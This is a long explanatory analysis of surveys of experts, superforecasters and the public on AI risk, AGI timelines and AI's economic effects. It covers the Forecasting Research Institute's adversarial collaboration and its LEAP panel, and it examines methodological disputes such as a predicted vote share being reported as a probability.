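One reason is that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast above 1%. The median sceptic would raise their forecast to 1% after the METR finding, but put the chance of that finding at only 1%. The median concerned participant put it at 25%.

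The median member of each group gave no weight to several popular topics of debate. These included whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. Many participants doubted that growth was clearly connected to the risk, and some pointed out that America had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI.

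For both groups, the question due by 2030 that would most change their forecasts was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would respond most if the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI. The concerned group would respond most if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic's forecast would not change at all in that case. For the typical pair, resolving the question about the researchers would widen the disagreement by about 10%, because the researchers will probably not halve their estimates, and the concerned participant would then become slightly more worried.

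All these weights depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and some evidence suggests they don't. The organisers asked participants twice how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two incidents. When concerned participants answered quickly, their median forecast of catastrophe in that case rose to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting forecast. Concerned participants also expected to react little to particular new AI policies, yet some lowered their forecasts that spring because of policy. With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking below the top few questions could be due to chance.

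Better questions may exist, and the project did not test whether several answers together might change people's minds more than any single one. But the small effects suggest that by 2030 both sides could know the answers to all 33 questions and still disagree about 2100.

### Where the sides agreed

Like the concerned group, the sceptics expected AI to become very capable. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, compared with 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics also gave AI a higher chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030 (20%, compared with 10%).

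The groups also came closer to agreeing on harm when the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and counted more outcomes. These outcomes, all caused by AI, included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's typical rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
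| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group sees a 40% chance of a very bad outcome and the sceptics a 30% chance. Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. The concerned group places almost all of the risk in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium.

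This agreement is weaker than the totals suggest, because the two sides reached them partly by worrying about different things. For the years before 2100, the concerned group gave its highest probability, 12%, to an AI deliberately causing extinction. The sceptics gave that 0.02%, but they gave 4% to people using AI to make life miserable for most of humanity, twice the concerned group's figure. There is also no evidence that people can forecast a thousand years ahead.

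The groups were furthest apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never. In follow-up interviews, sceptics said that AI might master most mental work and still leave a long tail of important tasks to people, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely. The wording of the question may account for part of the difference. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* asked whether the question covered people who follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems, or who gradually merge with machines. Some sceptics expected such a merger and thought it did not fit the question.

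### Why neither side moved

Lack of time or knowledge looks like the weakest explanation for the disagreement. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on AI alone and questioned specialists, and each group could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI researchers least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried, but this may be because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. When the collaboration tested the effect of more exposure directly, the sceptics' median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points.

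The result of that test may hold only for people with unusually firm views. The institute recruited its sceptics for their low forecasts in the tournament, so it probably left out people whom the tournament had already persuaded.

Karger and colleagues lean towards the explanation that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so there is little to correct such a habit. As evidence, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were, and made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. The overestimate is harder to explain in another way. The pattern in the forecasts is ambiguous, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people would also give ordinary short-run forecasts.

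The sceptics' forecasts are open to a similar objection. A sceptic who started at 0.1% and allowed a one-in-ten chance that 25% was the right figure would have moved to about 2.6%. The median sceptic ended at 0.12%, and so gave almost no weight to the judgement of 11 informed people. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most others had given higher ones, but still finished at 0.02%.

Still, even opponents who can run experiments together often do not change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated. The participants in the AI discussions had no experiment to run. They heard arguments, many of which they already knew, and received little new evidence.

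Different starting assumptions explain more of the detailed pattern of disagreement. The sceptics started from the slow pace at which the world usually changes and humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years, so they thought extinction by 2100 would require a long chain of unlikely events. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought that surviving alongside a more intelligent species would require a long chain of things to go right. Each side could therefore accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and believe that the other side was making the extraordinary claim.

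These assumptions fit both the sceptics' high forecasts for AI's abilities and their late date for its dominance. They also fit the cruxes. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem would cut the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged, because the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments in either direction and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

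But Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why people start from such different assumptions. Professional training, personality and social incentives are all possible causes, and if social incentives are responsible, a version of the stubbornness explanation would apply after all. Forecasting records have not settled which side deserves more trust. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that when the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions, it found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

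## A repeated panel of experts, forecasters and the public

The 2022 tournament lasted a few months, and its main questions concerned the year 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to track opinion over a longer period and include forecasts that could be checked against outcomes sooner. LEAP surveys its panel monthly and is due to run for at least three years. The institute published the first results in November 2025, and the panel had completed ten survey rounds, or "waves", by July 2026.

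### How the institute chose its panel

The institute wanted the people a government would be most likely to consult about AI, so Murphy and colleagues drew up lists in four fields. The computer scientists had written heavily cited papers or top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists had published influential work on technology, belonged to a standing panel of American economists or attended conferences on AI. The people from industry had contributed to leading AI models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and the policy experts were researchers at institutions prominent in the debate, such as Brookings. The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and 12 of them joined. Invited experts could recommend others.

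This produced a more varied group than the published researchers whom AI Impacts surveys, but persuading people to take part was just as hard. The institute had to expand its lists from 1,773 names to 4,013 to get enough respondents. Of the people on the longer lists, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. Most of the other 59 experts presumably came from recommendations. On the industry list, 57 of 1,640 people completed at least one survey.

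People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good, were also more likely to reply than others. Many of the movement's members worry about AI. People with such ties made up 14% of those first invited and 28% of respondents, on a broad definition that included anyone working mainly on AI safety. To correct for differences in who replied, the institute gives each expert a weight and adjusts the weights one characteristic at a time until the respondents resemble the invited group in age, experience, education and several other respects. The weighting cut the effective altruists' share to 12% and hardly changed the main results. This is good evidence against this particular bias, though weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded.

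The superforecasters and the public sample answer the same questions. The institute weights the public sample to match the American population by age, income, education, party and other characteristics. Most people in the sample had already taken part in long studies by the institute, so they have more practice at forecasting than most Americans.

Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spends 90. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules under which people do best by stating what they believe. One standard such rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and forecasts 70%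 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Forecasting 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.30.

Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and the best explanations win prizes. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. Panellists sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. One expert thought that nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another found the progress of the last three years "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems to follow.

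### The first forecasts for 2030 and 2040

The first three waves covered general progress, science, and the adoption of AI. These are some of the median expert forecasts:

| | Recent level | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US electricity used for AI | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship at least daily | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% | 20% | not asked |
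| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 19% | 75% | not asked |
| Private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion | $260 billion | not asked |

The median expert also gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040.

The expected effect on jobs was much smaller. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. A quarter of experts expected a fall of 4% or more. The experts were not asked how much of any change AI would cause.

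Murphy and colleagues divide the large uncertainty around these medians into disagreement between experts and each expert's own doubt, shown by the width of the range he or she gives. Across all the questions that allowed a range, disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation and individual doubt for 49%. Experts disagreed very widely on some questions. For example, a quarter of them thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in at least half of the sales revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought 10% or less.

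The public generally expected less progress than the experts did. It predicted less progress on 71% of the 68 forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant more progress, and more on 21%. The typical difference was modest. A randomly chosen expert would predict more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, leaving ties aside.

Superforecasters and experts were closer still, and the institute found no statistically significant difference between them on 69% of the forecasts. Where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less. They expected self-driving cars to make up 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts expected 20%. The main exception was drug discovery, where the superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of those sales in 2040 and the experts expected 25%.

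The four kinds of expert hardly differed. The researchers made 408 comparisons between pairs of fields and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. With only 68 to 119 people in each field, the survey could have missed small differences, but it would have detected a large and consistent gap, for example between economists and AI company staff.

### A share mistaken for a probability

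One result from the first wave drew criticism within days of publication. The institute had described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, based on what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people use it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can review research literature as well as a good PhD student, complete about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person around eight hours, and slowly load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario lies between them.

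Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. They cited the 23% as evidence that experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for instance, had predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

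But the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning.

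Three hypothetical panellists show how much this matters. Each estimates how likely rapid progress is, and how the panel would vote if it happens and if it doesn't.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it comes | Share choosing "rapid" if it does not | Average share expected | Most likely share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| B | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
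| C | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% | 5% |

B's average, for example, is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%. All three could therefore answer 23%, although C thinks rapid progress is eight times as likely as B does. Only A's answer equals their own probability of rapid progress, because A expects the whole panel to agree and be right. The same three people could answer 0%, 20% and 5% if they gave the share they thought most likely rather than the average over both cases. Anyone who misread the question would have given a probability instead of a share.

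The institute chose this wording because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, and without an agreed outcome it could not score the forecasts or reward accuracy. Intersubjective resolution avoids this problem by settling a question according to what a panel later says happened. A LEAP researcher defended the method in reply to Bouchard, on the grounds that a group's later judgement is usually better than one person's. The researcher added that LEAP had many other kinds of question, and that some of the institute's own staff found the scenarios less convincing than the other questions.

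The method is reasonable, but it was a mistake to ask what share of the panel would choose "rapid" and report the answer as a probability. Asking for the chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid" would have produced an actual probability, which the institute could still score.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the text, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. But if the researchers themselves confused the two questions, many respondents probably did too. The institute had already dropped another question, about AI use in schools, because so many people misunderstood it. Misreading might also help explain why the public gave the rapid scenario 26%, more than the experts' 23%, even though it expected less progress than the experts on most other questions.

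Bouchard's first complaint was that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress. Respondents had no option for a world in which AI stagnated, and the progress assumed in the lowest option might have raised their expectations. As evidence that wording can matter this much, Bouchard cited an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The LEAP researcher replied that the gap arose because very small probabilities are especially hard to measure, that respondents who expected even slower progress could still choose "slow", and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

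A test with a stagnation scenario would show whether the wording pulled answers upwards. But the slow scenario no longer looks like an ambitious minimum for thinking tasks. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems were solving important open problems in mathematics by August 2026.

### Dates without their reasons

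Wave 4, in late 2025, covered AI research and the companies that do it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, and expected people new to the workforce to remain about 7% of new hires at the biggest technology companies. The median expert also expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

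A second dispute about presentation followed Wave 5. The institute had asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of how accurately AI systems predict events. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post on 23 February 2026, the institute called the superforecasters the "most bullish group" on the subject.

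Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of those who gave early dates had explained in their written reasons that the test favoured machines. Its human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answered different questions, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions concerned weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. The institute also tested several systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass the human score by luck. The full report described this disagreement, but the blog post said only that the significance of the milestone was "debated".

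The complaint about the word "bullish" is fair, because a forecaster who thinks little of a test may expect a machine to pass it early. It does not affect the dates, which the institute reported correctly. Good Judgment also sells human forecasts, and its evidence for the superforecasters' lead soon went out of date. They still led the ForecastBench ranking in early 2026, but de Neufville reports that in July the institute found the best AI systems there statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters.

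Other contests had similar results. An AI won the seasonal forecasting cup on the website Metaculus in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. Both contests use different questions from ForecastBench, so the objections to ForecastBench's design do not explain their results.

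### Larger effects than a year before

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from the first wave, so the institute could check for the first time whether the same people had changed their minds. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would reach each level by 2040.

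*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the average level that people expected, counting only those who answered both times:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most and closed about half of their gap with the experts. Their most common choice for the most likely level changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

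On average, the panel came to expect somewhat more from AI over the nine months, which included the release of major new models, but individual forecasts moved in both directions. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. In the spring of 2026, the average expert gave AI a 35% chance of ending up at level 8, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10.

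The same wave asked when an AI model would complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Before the survey closed, a new model came close to the panel's forecast for the end of 2026 on this measure.

The specialists tended to expect AI's effects to be good as well as large. 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But about two-thirds of both experts and the public thought that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

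### When most of the panel would agree that AGI exists

In Wave 8, the panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The main text of *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a limit on cost. A footnote to the same post gives a harder definition, a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. The panel probably saw the first definition, and if so, the dates below refer to it.

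This question also uses intersubjective resolution. Respondents give the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists. Unlike answers to the scenario question, these are actual probabilities, but of the panel's agreement rather than of AGI's existence. A respondent who is 90% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and thinks there is a 90% chance that a majority would recognise it by then, should answer 81%. The panel's agreement could also come some years after AGI is built. Since the institute has committed to only a few years of surveys, whoever settles the question in 2065 will need to assemble a panel mostly of people who are now children or not yet born.

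The median expert gave an 80% chance of such a verdict before 2100. The panel's dates assume that the verdict comes, and multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives the overall chance:

| By | Chance, assuming a verdict before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's forecasts therefore imply that, more likely than not, no such verdict will have come by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 on a straight line between the forecasts for 2050 and 2065. A smooth curve through the forecasts for all three dates gives a similar answer, about 2056.

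The post's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI but omits the assumption behind it, which makes their forecast look about seven years earlier than it is. The superforecasters also gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true, with a median date of 2047 if it is. Their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is therefore 40%. If the rest of their forecast also runs three years ahead of the experts', they reach 50% around 2054.

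Both calculations multiply one median by another. An invented panel of three members, with the same medians as the real panel, shows how far off the result can be. The two cases differ only in which member gave which conditional answer.

| | Chance before 2100 | Case 1: chance by 2050, assuming so | Case 1: overall | Case 2: chance by 2050, assuming so | Case 2: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
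| D | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 30% | 28.5% |
| E | 80% | 80% | 64% | 80% | 64% |
| F | 50% | 30% | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% in both cases, but the median panellist's overall chance is 47.5% in the first and 28.5% in the second. If the people who were most confident that AGI would come also expected it soonest, D, E and F would say 80%, 50% and 30%, and the median would be exactly 40%. Real opinions probably tend towards this pattern, so the estimate of 2057 is likely to be close. The institute has both answers from every panellist, so it could calculate the exact figure.

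The LEAP date is later than 2042, the date researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024. That is surprising, because the AI Impacts milestone covers every task, including physical ones, and so should be harder to reach. Part of the gap arises because AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science and fitted curves that give "never" no probability, while a fifth of the LEAP probability falls after 2100 or on no verdict being reached. Without that fifth, the LEAP date would be 2050. The rest of the gap may come from the wording of the milestones, the need for a majority verdict or the wider mix of people on the LEAP panel.

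### Forecasts for a slow world and a fast one

The next two waves, between May and July 2026, reported no new dates for AGI. Respondents instead had to assume that one of the scenarios, slow or rapid, would describe AI in 2030, and then forecast what would follow. This avoids the problem with the original question, which required respondents to guess how the panel would vote.

The median expert's forecasts below come from two Forecasting Research Institute publications, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

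| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

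The experts thus expect rapid progress to make both the best and the worst outcomes more likely. Their 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress is still slightly below the 12% that AI specialists gave for a similar catastrophe in the 2022 tournament, which did not assume rapid progress. This may be because LEAP draws on a much broader set of experts. Many panellists doubted that better treatments alone would cut deaths from disease, since poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Panellists also did not expect people to become much happier in either scenario. People worldwide rated their lives at an average of 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6.

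The panel gave much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts' median date of 2035 is again conditional on the event happening, so their overall chance by 2035 is 0.62 × 0.5, or 31%.

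Another question shows how narrowly a milestone can be defined. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because Anthropic had already released the models.

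The conditional forecasts also allow a rough check on the disputed 23%. Without assuming any particular rate of progress, the experts saw a 0.3% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would happen by 2030, rising to 2% for the period to 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Each figure should be an average of their forecasts for the scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. If the moderate scenario is as dangerous as the slow one, the chance of rapid progress, *r*, must satisfy 0.3 = 1 × *r* + 0.08 × (1 − *r*), which gives 24%. The figures for 2050 give 25%. If moderate progress is riskier than slow progress, *r* must be lower. The calculation is only approximate because all of these figures are medians, but it suggests that in the spring of 2026 the experts put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at no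 more than about a quarter.

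## What economists expect if AI advances slowly, moderately or fast

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues asked five groups how far AI would advance by 2030 and how that would affect growth, jobs and incomes in the United States. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of the published results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts". Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3%) finished the survey, possibly because it took eight hours on average. The researchers then removed those who did not meet their criteria. They had hoped to recruit 50 famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, but recruited two.

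The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. For example, the weighting lowered the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5% a year, a change as large as some of the differences between groups.

### Forecasts for each scenario

Respondents first gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, using nearly the same scenarios as LEAP. In this survey, they estimated how likely each scenario was to be a future expert panel's most common choice. On average, the economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%.

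Respondents then forecast each economic outcome under each of the three scenarios, and also gave an overall forecast that took account of their uncertainty about AI. The overall forecast has to lie between the highest and lowest scenario forecasts, and the researchers asked experts and superforecasters to reconsider answers that didn't. Weighting the economists' median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 in each scenario by the average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or 2.5%, the same as their median overall forecast.

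| Median economist | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Productivity growth a year, 2025–2029 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Productivity growth a year, 2045–2049 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
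| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 73.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work.

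The overall growth forecast of 2.5% is close to the recent American average but higher than most official and private forecasts. Eight of the nine that Karger and colleagues compared it with were between 1.9% and 2.1% for the years to 2029. Under rapid progress, the American economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast. Growth of 3.5% would still be slower than the 4.06% average of 1951 to 1973, and far below the roughly 30% that some writers on AI consider possible.

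The economists expected more people to leave the labour force than to be counted as unemployed. Under rapid progress, they forecast that participation would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, while unemployment would reach only 6%. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. They expected participation in 2050 to be 4.2 points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, a difference of about 11 million people at the current population. The researchers describe this as roughly 10 million lost jobs, but that figure would include people who stopped working because AI had made them rich enough, which some respondents expected. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected workers' share of output to fall from 55% to 45%, but the median household's income to rise from about $81,000 to $100,000 after inflation.

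The other groups gave similar forecasts, except for growth in the late 2040s. The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Growth 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) |
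| Growth 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |
| Productivity growth 2045–2049, if rapid | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Participation 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation 2050, if rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Richest 10%'s wealth 2050, if rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

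The AI experts' 5.3% is the only forecast in the table that looks clearly different from the economists', and it comes from just 47 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 7.0%, and the economists' runs from 3.0% to 4.0%. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from very small to several percentage points.

A few economists also gave extreme forecasts that the medians don't show. One put the 10th percentile for growth in the late 2040s at −100%, to represent at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The same economist's best case was 20% growth, "material utopia for all".

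The groups differed more over policy than over the economy. Among economists, 72% supported retraining for displaced workers, as did 79% of the public. Only 14% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, although the economists expected it to raise labor force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey. Many of them thought the guaranteed jobs would be unproductive.

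### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Two people may forecast different growth because they expect AI to advance at different speeds, or because they expect the same advances to have different effects. A reader can't tell which from their overall forecasts. In both invented cases below, Ana forecasts 3.5% growth and Ben forecasts 2.3%. In case 1 they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is, and in case 2 only about how much growth rapid progress would bring.

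| | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: Ana | 50% | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Case 1: Ben | 10% | 5% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Case 2: Ana | 30% | 7% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Case 2: Ben | 30% | 3% | 2% | 2.3% |

Karger and colleagues separate the two kinds of disagreement with a variance decomposition, which splits the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into parts that add up to the total.

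Comparing people's forecasts for the same scenario measures their disagreement about the economy. In case 1, Ana and Ben agree on these forecasts, so this part is zero. In case 2, their forecasts for rapid progress are each two percentage points from the midpoint of 5%, so the variance is 4. Rapid progress has a 30% chance, so it contributes 0.3 × 4, or 1.2.

The researchers measure disagreement about AI by comparing the probabilities people give to rapid progress. In case 1, Ana's and Ben's probabilities are each 20 percentage points from their average of 30%. Growth is three percentage points higher under rapid progress, so a 20-point difference in its probability changes expected growth by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, which is 0.36 when squared. In case 2, the part due to disagreement about AI is zero.

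The rest of the variance comes from each person's own uncertainty. If Ana and Ben both give every growth forecast a standard deviation of one percentage point, that adds 1.0 to the variance in each case. Not knowing which scenario will happen adds 1.53 in case 1 and 1.89 in case 2. The last column shows the result for the economists' actual growth forecasts to 2030.

| Source of variance | Case 1 | Case 2 | Economists |
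|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 35% | 24% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0% | 29% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 53% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 12% | 0% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Their disagreement with each other is almost entirely about what AI would do to the economy. This holds for every outcome tested. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects within each scenario accounts for 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about how likely each scenario is accounts for 0.2%.

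This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 conclusion that forecasters disagree mainly about AI and largely agree about the economics. But the 0.3% is so small partly because the economists expected similar growth in all three scenarios. Their growth forecasts for rapid progress were only about one percentage point higher than for the other two, so even large differences in how likely they thought rapid progress was hardly changed expected growth. If the gap had been ten points, the same differences in probability would have added 100 times as much variance. Cunningham could therefore still be right about a wider debate that includes people who expect rapid AI progress to bring growth of 20% or 30%.

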